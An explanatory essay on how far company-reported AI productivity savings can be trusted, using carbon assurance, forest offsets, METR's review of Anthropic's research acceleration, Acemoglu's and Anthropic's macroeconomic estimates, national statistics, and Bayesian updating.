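Berg and colleagues used almost 20,000 annual emissions figures from 2016 to 2021 to compare listed companies that had paid for assurance (independent checks) with those that had not. After controlling for industry, country, year and several measures of size, they found that companies with assurance reported 9.5% higher carbon intensity (emissions relative to revenue). If reporting explains the whole difference, the companies without assurance were leaving out almost 9% of their emissions.

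That may be too simple, because the study compares different companies rather than the same company before and after a check. Heavy polluters may face more pressure to have their figures assured, in which case part of the 9.5% is real pollution. The companies with assurance also cut their carbon intensity by 3.3% the following year, so they may have taken emissions more seriously in general. More direct evidence comes from three EU countries that made assurance mandatory, where the same companies' carbon accounting improved after the change.

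Anyone who takes the figures at face value will rank the checked companies below their unchecked competitors. The same would happen with AI savings. If one bank reported $300 million in checked savings and a similar bank reported $500 million unchecked, the first bank could easily have saved more.

A 9.5% correction is small compared with the possible errors in AI savings, where the same office assistant could be valued at $82.8 million or $3.4 million depending on what the company counted. Companies have invoices for the fuel their own vehicles and boilers burn, which limits how far they can understate those emissions.

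### Forest credits that passed verification

Outside checks worked much less well for forest carbon credits. Each credit represents one tonne of carbon dioxide that a project has kept out of the atmosphere, and companies buy credits to offset their own emissions. A project that protects a forest calculates its credits roughly like this:

Credits = (forest loss expected without the project − actual forest loss) × tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare

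An independent verifier has to approve the calculation before a registry, usually the one run by the non-profit Verra, issues any credits. The project's developer chooses and pays the verifier.

Suppose a developer expects the area to lose 1,000 hectares without the project, and satellite images show that it lost 200. The developer earns credits for 800 hectares. If the area would really have lost only 250 hectares without the project, the project saved 50, and the credits overstate its effect by a factor of 16. The verifier could measure the 200 hectares perfectly and still miss this overstatement.

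West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation*, checked the expected forest losses at 26 projects in six countries. For each project, they built a synthetic control, a weighted combination of unprotected areas that resembled the project area before the project began. They then compared deforestation in the two and found that most projects had not significantly reduced it. The 18 projects with enough public data had expected to generate 89 million credits by 2020, but the researchers estimated that only 5.4 million, about 6%, corresponded to real reductions.

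Verra disputed the result, and some forest scientists argued that the control areas had faced less danger than the projects. The objection is reasonable, because a synthetic control is also an estimate of something nobody can observe. But the controls would have to be badly wrong in the same direction at many projects to explain a 94% gap. In November 2023, Verra introduced a new method under which it supplies the baseline from regional data instead of leaving each developer to estimate it.

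A company calculates AI savings the way forest credits are calculated, by subtracting its actual cost from the cost it expected. A reviewer can confirm the actual cost exactly, but the expected cost is only the company's estimate. Carbon emissions are easier to check than savings because they physically happened. Even an independent and thorough reviewer who approves an AI savings figure without testing that estimate is in the same position as the forest verifiers.

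### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, which ran the trials with software developers, has done the closest thing to an outside audit of an AI productivity figure. In 2026 it examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI's acceleration of research. According to the summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic publishes risk reports that discuss how close it is to the threshold.

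In May, METR (2026) had already judged that one of them, Anthropic's February report, did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR said the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. It also cited its own research on how badly people answer such questions.

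#### Access and evidence

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that Anthropic invited METR to look at its internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. It interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on test results, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

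*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR's access was limited. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

METR's main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they rose after that.

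| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He writes that, based on the public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace.

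This is still a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed as well. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation, but one employee told it that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic also seems to have had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which would make the later rise look larger. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On that estimate, AI would have added 80% to the old pace if the pace has doubled, but 32% if it is now only 1.4 times as fast.

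Measures of activity at Anthropic rose much more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. According to Brinsa, staff said in informal polls in October that the company's best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. A forecaster who mistook either figure for the speed of progress would have put it at four to six times METR's estimate.

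#### A published figure that was too low

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. METR later read the private version. Brinsa reports that the central estimate there was a speedup of just under 2x, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2x. METR calculated from the private version's numbers that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97x. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

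METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but concluded that Anthropic's report had understated the acceleration and that the company had plausibly already crossed its threshold.

The numerical error may have been tiny, since 1.97 is less than two, but it mattered because it was next to a threshold, like the readings just under the legal limit in Gujarat. Unlike those readings, Anthropic's statement matched its private central estimate, and nothing in METR's findings suggests that anyone falsified it. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic also admitted in the August report that it was less confident than before that it was below the threshold.

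Companies usually have more to gain from exaggerating what AI does for them than from understating it. Here the incentives were mixed, because a high figure might impress investors but would also raise safety questions and show competitors what was possible. Forecasters therefore can't assume that every company figure is too high. Whether a figure is too high or too low probably depends on what the company would have to do or explain if it were larger.

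Anthropic later moved towards METR's view. Shortly before METR published its report, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, five days after the report, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. METR's report may have prompted the change, but the earlier wording suggests that Anthropic was close to making it anyway.

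#### What readers could not check

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report opens with a statement that METR could share its main conclusions freely but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential details could help its competitors speed up their own work. METR was allowed to list the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kinds are missing but have to trust METR about what that evidence shows.

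An October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had the opposite problem, because it was based only on Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed the review, but it redacted nothing. The two cases suggest that reviewers with more access have to withhold more of what they learn, because some of it is information the company has good reason to keep private. The November assessment was more useful despite its redactions, because METR could test Anthropic's claim against data instead of judging how well the company had argued it.

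### Checking a bank's AI savings

The cases differ in who appointed the checker, who set the baseline and whether anyone repeated the work.

| Case | Who chose and paid the checker | Who set the baseline | Repeat checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | None needed | None |
| Gujarat, new system | A lottery chose, a central fund paid | None needed | 20% of readings |
| Forest credits | The project developer | The developer | Only later, by academics |
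| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic invited METR, donors fund it | METR, from past progress | None by other outsiders |

Suppose a bank wants a credible check of a figure like Bank of America's $800 million in benefits from 130 projects that cost $400 million.

The bank should not let the managers who run the projects choose the reviewer. The board's audit committee could appoint the reviewer for a fixed term of several years, at a flat fee that covers the work, so that the reviewer wouldn't lose next year's contract over a disappointing result. The bank would still be paying the reviewer, so a group of banks could go further by contributing to a common fund and letting a regulator or an investors' association assign reviewers by lottery, as in Gujarat.

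The reviewer would need the raw data (usage logs, call records, payroll and invoices) and a list of every AI project the bank has started. If the bank supplied only the 130 successful projects, the reviewer could confirm each one and never learn about 50 others that cost $100 million and saved nothing.

The baseline needs the most attention. Ideally the bank would write down before each launch how it will count the savings, and would keep some teams or customers without the tool for comparison. For projects already under way, the reviewer could split the total by quality of evidence. The result might be $250 million measured against a control group, $350 million from before-and-after comparisons and $200 million from managers' estimates. That split would help a forecaster more than a sign-off on the $800 million total. If a tool has no usable baseline, the reviewer should say so and leave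 its savings out of the assured total.

A second team should then repeat part of the work. Suppose it re-estimates 26 projects, a fifth of the total, and finds a benefit of $112 million, which is 70% of the $160 million the bank had claimed for them. If the other projects are similar, the gross benefit is $560 million instead of $800 million. The net benefit falls from $400 million to $160 million, so a 30% error in the gross figure becomes a 60% error in the net one. A simple random sample could miss the few large projects that often produce most of a bank's savings, so the team should give those a higher chance of selection.

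If a tool has no control group, repeating the measurement properly requires creating one. The bank could withdraw the tool from a few randomly chosen teams for a month, though it would likely meet the same reluctance that METR did in its second trial.

Finally, the bank should publish enough for outsiders to judge the check. It could disclose the method, the split by type of evidence and the 70% that remained after the repeat check without revealing how its fraud models work. It could also follow METR in listing what it has withheld.

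All this would cost money, and the amount spent on a check helps readers judge how thorough it was. In Gujarat, the low price of an audit was evidence that auditors weren't taking the samples. If a bank pays a reviewer for two weeks to verify the savings from 130 projects, the reviewer has less than a day for each, which is enough to check the arithmetic but not the baseline.

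## From company savings to national productivity

Suppose a thorough review confirms Bank of America's figures, which put AI's annual cost to the bank at $400 million and its annual savings at $800 million. The net benefit of $400 million would be a little over 0.001% of US output, which is roughly $32 trillion a year. Nearly 600 companies would have to do as well to raise output by 0.7%, and few companies are as large as Bank of America.

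Dividing a company's saving by national output can measure the resulting gain in national productivity, even though the saving also affects the company's suppliers, customers and competitors. Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, gives the conditions under which this calculation is valid.

### Hulten's theorem

In words, the theorem is:

National productivity gain ≈ the sum, over all activities, of (cost saving in the activity × the activity's share of output)

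If an activity accounts for a fifth of all spending and becomes 10% more productive, national output rises by about 2%. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) likewise shows that a 10% fall in the productivity of a technology with that share of spending reduces total output by 2%. A forecaster doesn't need to trace how the saving spreads from one industry to the next, because market prices already reflect what the freed resources are worth elsewhere.

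*How production networks amplify economic growth* (2018) gives the version for whole industries, which in slightly simplified symbols is:

ΔT/T ≈ Σ (Mᵢ/Y) × γᵢ

T is total factor productivity, Mᵢ is the sales of industry i, Y is gross domestic product (GDP) and γᵢ is that industry's own productivity growth. Σ means adding up the results for every industry.

The weights Mᵢ/Y add up to more than one because industries also sell to each other. Suppose a mill sells $50 of flour to a bakery, which sells $100 of bread. GDP is $100, the value of the bread, so the mill has a weight of 0.5 and the bakery a weight of 1. If both become 10% more productive, output rises by about 15%, because the bakery makes more bread from the same ingredients and also gets cheaper flour.

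The theorem describes the long run, after workers and equipment have moved to new uses. It is most accurate for small changes, and it assumes markets are competitive enough that prices are close to costs.

### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, used the theorem for one of the best-known forecasts of AI's economic effect. He first circulated it in 2024 and published the final version in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). The calculation uses the share of tasks that AI affects and the average cost saving on them. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024) restates most of his original inputs.

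| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | | 19.9% |
| Exposed tasks worth automating within ten years | 19.9% × about 23% | 4.6% |
| Cost saving on those tasks | 27% of labour cost × 0.57 | 15.4% |
| Gain in total factor productivity over ten years | 4.6% × 15.4% | 0.71% |

The 0.57 is labour's share of the cost of the tasks. AI that cuts labour costs by 27% reduces the total cost by a smaller percentage, because companies also pay for equipment and buildings. The 27% is the average effect in two experiments with early generative AI tools.

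A gain of 0.71% over ten years is about 0.07% a year. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a Marginal Revolution blog post on the draft, points out that readers could easily mistake the ten-year total for an annual rate. Acemoglu thought the true gain would be below 0.55%, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn, and many of the remaining tasks have no clear measure of success to learn from. In Fortune (2024), he used a slightly lower cost saving of about 14%, which gives a gain of 0.66%.

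These inputs are now out of date. The experiments tested models far weaker than today's, and AI can do many tasks that Acemoglu left out.

#### Replacing his cost saving with a company's

Goldman Sachs's median of around 30%, a typical company claim, would not raise this estimate if it means 30% more output per hour. Each task would then take 23% less time, which is a smaller saving than Acemoglu's 27%. The table shows the ten-year gain for several savings, first using his 4.6% of tasks and then the full 19.9% of tasks that are exposed.

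| Labour saving on each task | 4.6% of tasks | 19.9% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 23% (30% more output per hour) | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| 27% (Acemoglu) | 0.7% | 3.1% |
| 31% (45% more output per hour, as IBM reports for Bob) | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| 80% (Anthropic's estimate for Claude) | 2.1% | 9.1% |

Even if AI did 4.6% of tasks with no labour, the productivity gain would be only 2.6%. Counting all the tasks exposed to AI raises every estimate more than fourfold. The forecast therefore depends more on the share of tasks than on whether it uses Acemoglu's saving or one that a typical company claims, and a company's report of a 30% gain in customer support provides little evidence about that share.

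### Later estimates

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), a later study of consultants, data analysts and managers, also used Acemoglu's framework. It found that each year of progress in AI models cut the time people needed for a task by 8%, and projected an average productivity boost of 175% over the next decade. Multiplying that boost by the 0.57 labour share and the 19.9% of tasks gives a national gain of about 20%, or 28 times Acemoglu's.

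The larger boost explains a factor of 6.5. The rest comes from counting every exposed task, including those Acemoglu thought companies wouldn't find worth automating within ten years. With his 4.6% share of tasks, the gain would be 4.6% instead of 20%.

The 175% is also a gain in output per hour, not a cost saving. A worker who produces 175% more per hour needs 64% less time for each task. Using 64% gives a national gain of 7.2% with all exposed tasks and 1.7% with Acemoglu's share of them. The higher estimate rightly allows for better models, which Acemoglu's doesn't, but much of the difference comes from the arithmetic and the choice of tasks.

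Other researchers think AI matched Acemoglu's ten-year total within two years. *Fed study* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites earlier St. Louis Fed research estimating that generative AI raised productivity by 1.1% between 2022 and late 2024. That would be a large gain for such a new technology, though this estimate and Acemoglu's may not measure the same kind of productivity.

### Why adding up company gains gives too much

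Hulten's theorem adds up savings of labour and other resources. Companies' figures for the value of AI include more than these savings, and even a correct figure can overstate a company's contribution to the national total.

Some of the gain may be sales taken from rivals. Suppose two banks each use AI to write better offers, and each wins $100 million of revenue from the other's customers. If each bank tests the offers by withholding them from a random group, it will correctly find a gain of $100 million, even though the banks' combined revenue hasn't changed. The control group can't detect this, because the loss appears in the other bank's accounts. The problem affects any figure that includes added revenue, as those of Santander and DBS do.

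Forecasters can also double-count gains by adding an AI supplier's revenue to its customers' savings. Suppose a bank pays an AI company $400 million for tools that save it $800 million in labour, and the AI company spends $300 million providing them. The bank's reported savings and the AI company's reported revenue add up to $1.2 billion. The real gain to the economy is $500 million, which is the value of the labour saved minus the resources used to provide the tools. The bank keeps $400 million of that gain and the AI company keeps $100 million.

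This differs from the case of the mill and the bakery, whose weights correctly added up to more than one. Both had improved their own work. If only the mill had improved, the bakery's saving on flour would be the mill's gain seen from the customer's side, and a forecaster should count it only once.

Early adopters probably also differ from other companies. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) reviews research finding that companies that invested in AI grew faster, mainly through new products, but that larger companies got most of the benefit. Fortune wrote in April 2026 that the 81% of US firms not yet using AI were leaving "a substantial productivity dividend on the table". That assumes they would gain as much as the firms that chose to adopt it. Suppose firms that produce a fifth of output adopt AI and gain 3%, and the rest would gain only 1%. Universal adoption would then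 raise output by 1.4%, less than half the 3% that the early adopters' results suggest.

Finally, Acemoglu's calculation treats all the saved time as a cost saving. With a realisation share of 40%, his estimate of 0.71% falls to 0.28%. A company can turn all the saved time into lower costs by laying off employees, but the national gain still depends on whether they find other work and how productive they are in it. Hulten's theorem assumes that they find work, but that may take years.

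### What company figures leave out

Company figures can also miss gains. If competition forces every insurer to pass its AI savings on to customers, none will report higher profits, but their customers will have more money to spend on other things. Most company figures leave out better service at the same price.

Savings figures also miss gains from new companies. A firm that starts with AI and ten employees has no earlier costs to compare itself with, so it can't report a saving, even though it may do work that takes an older competitor a hundred people. If it wins customers from that competitor, national productivity rises because work moves to a more efficient company, but the older company's AI figure doesn't include that gain.

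National statistics are supposed to capture lower prices and better quality, but they don't always. Suppose a studio used to sell 100 animations at $100 each, and with AI it sells 200 at $50. Its revenue is $10,000 either way. If statisticians record that the price has halved, they will correctly find that output has doubled, but they may find no growth if they treat the new animations as an inferior product.

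Lichtenberg reports that Serdar Ozkan, one of the St. Louis Fed economists who studied earnings calls, suggests AI may be producing gains of this kind, because whatever it makes abundant also becomes less valuable. This is a good reason not to judge AI by companies' revenue. It explains flat national productivity less well, because statisticians adjust for the price changes they can measure.

### Anthropic's estimate from Claude conversations

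AI companies can see a wider range of tasks than any single customer can. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used 100,000 conversations to estimate AI's effect on the US economy. Anthropic sells Claude, so it benefits from a high estimate, but it published its method in enough detail for others to check.

Anthropic had Claude read each conversation and estimate how long a professional would have needed to do the task without AI, and how long the user had spent on it with AI. Claude estimated that the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and that AI cut the time by about 80%. The company then matched the tasks to a US government list of what people do in each occupation. It weighted each task by Claude's estimate of the share of working time the task takes, and by the occupation's share of all wages.

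Anthropic concluded that current models could add 1.8 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth over ten years if the whole economy adopted them. It estimated the corresponding gain in total factor productivity at about 1.1 points a year, some 15 times Acemoglu's estimate. Software developers accounted for 19% of the gain in labour productivity.

#### Checking the 1.8 points

Anthropic converted each time saving into a logarithm before averaging. This barely changes small savings, but an 80% saving counts as 161%, because it makes a task five times as fast and the natural logarithm of 5 is 1.61. A gain of 1.8 points a year is about 18% over ten years, so if every affected task had the average saving of 80%, those tasks would account for 11% of the country's wages (18% ÷ 161%).

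Using the logarithm means assuming that people keep spending as much time on a task after AI speeds it up, and that the extra output is worth having, though each addition is worth less than the last. Suppose an analyst spends one hour in ten writing reports and AI lets her write them five times as fast. If she keeps spending an hour on reports, the logarithm gives a gain of about 17%. If she writes the same number of reports as before, she frees 48 minutes and can produce about 9% more in total. The logarithm's assumption may be right for software, where companies often have a long list of things they would like to build, but it is less plausible for invoices.

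The 80% is Claude's own estimate, and Anthropic tested only part of it. It asked Claude to predict, from titles and descriptions, how long 1,000 software tasks had taken. Claude's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. This is a respectable result, but rank correlation only measures how well Claude ordered the tasks by length. Doubling every estimate would leave the correlation unchanged and make the calculated savings much too large, and Anthropic found that Claude did tend to overestimate. The test also didn't cover the time people spend with AI, which is the other half of the calculation.

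Claude can't see what users do after a conversation ends, such as checking or rewriting its answer. Randomised trials, which usually measure the whole task, have found smaller savings. Anthropic lists results of 56%, 40%, 26%, 14% and less than zero, though mostly for older models. If the average saving were 40%, the 1.8 points would fall to about 0.6.

People also bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well, but Anthropic applied the savings from those conversations to every instance of the same task in the economy. A teacher may save three hours on an unusually tedious lesson plan, but that doesn't mean every lesson plan would take three hours less. On the other hand, Anthropic counted no gain for any task missing from its sample, and it assumed AI wouldn't improve for ten years. Models have already improved a great deal since it collected the data, so the estimate could be too low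 for the models people use now.

#### The revision for tasks that fail

In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) revised the estimate to allow for failed tasks. It had Claude judge whether each task succeeded and multiplied the time saving by the success rate. It also tested how the estimate changes if the tasks that AI doesn't speed up hold back the rest of a job. Teachers who plan lessons faster, for example, still spend the same time in the classroom.

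| Assumption | Claude's app, points a year | Business software using Claude, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Savings multiplied by the success rate | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Success rate and bottlenecks together | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The revisions are in the right direction, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a lower number. But multiplying by the success rate ignores the time spent on failed attempts. Suppose a task takes 90 minutes alone and 18 with AI, and AI fails a third of the time. After a failure, the user has spent 18 minutes and still has 90 minutes of work to do, so the average time is 48 minutes. That reduces the 1.8 points to about 0.7, before allowing for any bottlenecks. The true reduction may be smaller, because people often notice a failure early or can use part of a bad answer.

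Bottlenecks could also turn out to be unimportant. Anthropic calculates that the gain would be 2.2 to 2.6 points, before adjusting for failure, if workers can easily shift towards the tasks that AI speeds up most.

A more serious problem, disclosed in a footnote, is that Anthropic chose a cutoff for the revision because it reproduced the earlier estimate of 1.8 points. The cutoff is the number of conversations a task must appear in to count toward the estimate. Anthropic set it at 200, in a sample of a million conversations instead of the earlier 100,000. With a cutoff of 15, the estimate would have been about 5 points.

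The difference arises because a larger sample contains more rare tasks, and the method counts a saving across the whole economy for each one, even if hardly anyone uses AI for it. The difference is unrelated to how well AI works. So the two reports' agreement at 1.8 points isn't independent confirmation, and equally defensible choices could have made the estimate several times larger or smaller. In a later report, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had been unable to see Claude's impact outside user sessions and presented early results from a new survey of users. A survey can help with that, but it measures the gains users perceive.

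### What national statistics show

US productivity has grown faster in recent years, but mostly for reasons other than improved technology. *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026) compares three periods using San Francisco Fed data.

| Average growth per year | 1996–2004 | 2005–2022 | 2023 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 3.3% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Total factor productivity | 2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

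Labour productivity growth has risen by one percentage point since 2023, while total factor productivity growth has risen by only 0.2 points. More equipment and heavier use of existing workers and machines contributed 1.3 points of the recent 2.5% growth in labour productivity, nearly double their earlier contribution.

If AI caused the whole 0.2-point increase, it would have added about 0.65% to total factor productivity in just over three years, almost as much as Acemoglu expected in ten. But the data are much too noisy to show whether it did. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* series, updated in August 2026, adjusts for how intensively companies use workers and machines. Adjusted growth fell from an annual rate of 2.35% in the third quarter of 2025 to −2.19% in the second quarter of 2026. Over those four quarters it averaged −0.42%, compared with 1.1% without the adjustment.

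Official figures also change after publication. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* first estimated that labour productivity grew 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. The Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) then raised the estimate to 2.4%. The annual rate for the third quarter alone rose from 3.6% to 4.9%, and this 1.3-point revision is larger than the yearly effect Anthropic calculates after allowing for failed tasks.

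Annual growth in total factor productivity, which the bureau reports in a separate series, slowed from 1.5% in 2024 to 0.8% in 2025, according to Wichita Liberty's *America's Economic Engine Is Still Running*. AI use was spreading at the time, so the slowdown is mild evidence against a large early effect from AI, though many other things affect productivity growth in a single year.

#### Industries that use AI most

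If AI were behind the faster growth, industries that use it more should have sped up more. The evidence is mixed. Li finds that of the four industries with the highest AI adoption, only professional services contributed more to productivity growth in 2024 and 2025 than before the pandemic, though its increase was the largest of any industry. The other three were information, finance and education. A Kansas City Fed analysis that Lichtenberg cites found that a few industries accounted for most of the recent gains.

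By contrast, Fortune reports that Goldman Sachs data show productivity accelerating in industries with higher AI adoption. The results may differ because of the periods and industries compared. Even a clear link wouldn't prove that AI raised productivity, since industries that were already growing fast may have more money and more reason to try it.

### Other explanations for faster growth

AI can raise measured productivity without making its users more productive. GSFM's *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026), a fund manager's commentary, argues that much of recent US growth came from spending on AI infrastructure, which adds to output but needs few workers. A $10 billion data centre counts as output when a company builds it, even if nobody ever uses it. The effect is smaller than total spending suggests, because many of the chips are imported and GDP excludes imports.

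Official figures may also undercount hours worked. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* describes speculation that immigrants without legal status are missing from part of the data. Employers often include them in total headcount but leave them out of unemployment insurance records, which require names and Social Security numbers. Statisticians then use those records to correct the headcount figures. If output grew by 3% and true hours by 1%, but the corrected data showed no growth in hours, labour productivity would appear to grow by 3% instead of about 2%. A constant undercount wouldn't affect growth, so this could explain faster measured productivity growth only if the number of missing workers had risen.

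Companies can also get more from the same workforce for a while by working people and machines harder. The adjusted San Francisco Fed series is meant to remove this effect, which is why it looks so much worse than the unadjusted one. These explanations could all be true at once, and AI could still have made a modest contribution.

### What company profits show

The savings that companies report may also show up in their profits. S&P 500 earnings per share grew by 31% in the second quarter of 2026, excluding one-time income from stakes in private companies, according to Goldman Sachs figures in *When will AI start boosting corporate earnings?*. About half of that growth came from companies that build or supply AI infrastructure, whose earnings rose by 54%.

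Those earnings show that other companies are spending heavily on AI, but they don't show that the spending has paid off. A chipmaker's revenue is a cost to the cloud company that buys its chips, and the cloud company's revenue is a cost to the bank that rents them.

The median company outside the energy sector increased its earnings by 14%, and Goldman Sachs found no significant difference between companies that quantified AI productivity gains and the rest. *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector*, from the investment firm Apollo, goes further and states that AI has delivered "zero financial payoff" to US companies outside technology.

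Goldman's comparison doesn't establish that AI's effect is zero. Earnings grew three percentage points faster at the companies that gave productivity figures. A company with costs of $90 and a profit of $10 would have to cut its costs by only 30 cents, or a third of one percent, to raise its profit by 3%. A saving of that size in every company would be almost half of Acemoglu's ten-year gain, but the comparison couldn't reliably distinguish it from chance. Profits can also stay flat when companies pass their savings on to customers.

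The results are better evidence against very large gains. If AI were already cutting ordinary companies' total costs by 5%, and they were keeping the savings, the profit of a company like this one would rise by 45%, which someone would probably have noticed.

### The J-curve and the 1990s

Many economists expect the gains to come later. Their usual explanation is the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity falls or stagnates after companies adopt an important new technology, then rises well above its old level.

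Suppose a company has 100 employees who produce 100 units a year. It moves ten of them to redesigning its processes around AI, and for a year the remaining 90 produce 90 units. National accounts barely measure the value of the new process those ten are building, so the company's productivity appears to fall by 10%. The next year, all 100 return to production and, with the better process, make 115 units. Measured productivity rises by 28%, from 90 units to 115, although the real improvement over the original 100 units is 15%. A forecaster who looked at only one of these years would be too pessimistic after the first or too optimistic after the second.

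Computers followed a similar path. The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In the early 1990s many companies tried "reengineering", or redesigning their operations, often around computers. Maricic cites a 1994 survey in which 67% of 99 completed projects had poor or mediocre results. US productivity growth still sped up later in the decade, and information technology accounted for roughly two-thirds of the speedup.

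Labour productivity began to accelerate around the middle of 1996, but the change was hard to recognise at the time. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate whether the economy is in a period of high or low productivity growth. With data only up to 1997, the model showed a rising probability of a high-growth period but no certainty. Forecasters at the time knew even less, because they had only the unrevised figures.

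The model's estimated probability of a high-growth period at the end of 2025 was 57% based on labour productivity and 21% based on total factor productivity. Labour productivity also gave the more optimistic signal in the mid-1990s. The comparison is encouraging but weak evidence, because a temporary rise in labour productivity would look the same at first. Adjusted total factor productivity also fell in each of the next two quarters.

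#### How far the precedent goes

Today's disappointing projects do not prove that AI will fail to raise national productivity. In the 1990s, two-thirds of the reengineering projects disappointed, but national productivity still rose, partly because some companies succeeded and partly because manufacturers made computers more efficiently. The average of company results in 1994 would therefore have been a poor forecast of national productivity in 1999.

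But disappointing results aren't evidence of a coming boom either, because a technology that never pays off also begins with heavy spending and poor returns. Economists remember computers and electricity because they eventually succeeded, so a forecaster who compares AI only with them assumes much of what he or she wants to find out. Published company figures have the same selection problem.

The J-curve also applies only to AI investment that national accounts miss, such as new processes and skills. The accounts do record data centres and chips, as investment when companies buy them and as capital afterwards. A forecaster who uses the J-curve to explain weak productivity should therefore look for evidence that companies are reorganising their work, and that output per worker is rising in those that reorganised early.

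The precedent also doesn't show when any productivity gains from AI would arrive. Aakash Kalyani, another of the St. Louis Fed economists, told Lichtenberg that new technologies typically take 20 to 30 years to spread, and that a lag of only three to five years for AI would be "a huge change". AI has spread unusually fast so far, which could shorten the wait, but companies may still need years to retrain people and reorganise their work.

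## How much a published figure should move a forecast

When a bank announces that AI has saved it $800 million, a forecaster should ask how likely the bank would have been to publish that figure if AI's effect were small. If the bank would have been almost as likely to publish it then as if the effect were large, the forecast should hardly change.

### Bayes' rule

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that AI is having a large effect on national productivity and a 70% chance that the effect is small. A bank then volunteers a large AI savings figure. The forecaster thinks the bank would do this with probability 0.6 if the effect is large and 0.4 if it is small, because some projects go well in either case and the bank can choose which to describe. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives:

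Chance of a large effect = (0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.18 ÷ 0.46 = 39%

In other words, out of 100 imaginary economies, AI has a large effect in 30, and the announcement appears in 18 of those. AI has a small effect in the other 70, and the announcement appears in 28 of those. So AI has a large effect in 18 of the 46 economies with an announcement.

Now suppose an outside reviewer has tested the savings against a control group. The forecaster still puts the probability of seeing such a figure at 0.6 if the effect is large, but at only 0.1 if it is small. The chance of a large effect rises to 0.18 ÷ 0.25, or 72%. The check makes the figure more convincing because a reviewer would rarely confirm such a figure for a bank with small savings.

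The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. It is 1.5 for the voluntary claim and 6 for the checked one. A ratio of 1 would leave the forecast unchanged, however large the reported savings.

Suppose a large effect means AI adds 1 percentage point a year to productivity growth and a small one means it adds 0.1 points. Weighting these effects by their probabilities, the forecaster would start with a forecast of 0.37 points and raise it to 0.45 after the voluntary claim or 0.75 after the checked one.

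Silence is also evidence. If the bank volunteers no figure, the chance of a large effect falls from 30% to 22%. A forecaster who raises the estimate after every claim but never lowers it after silence will be too optimistic, even if every claim is true.

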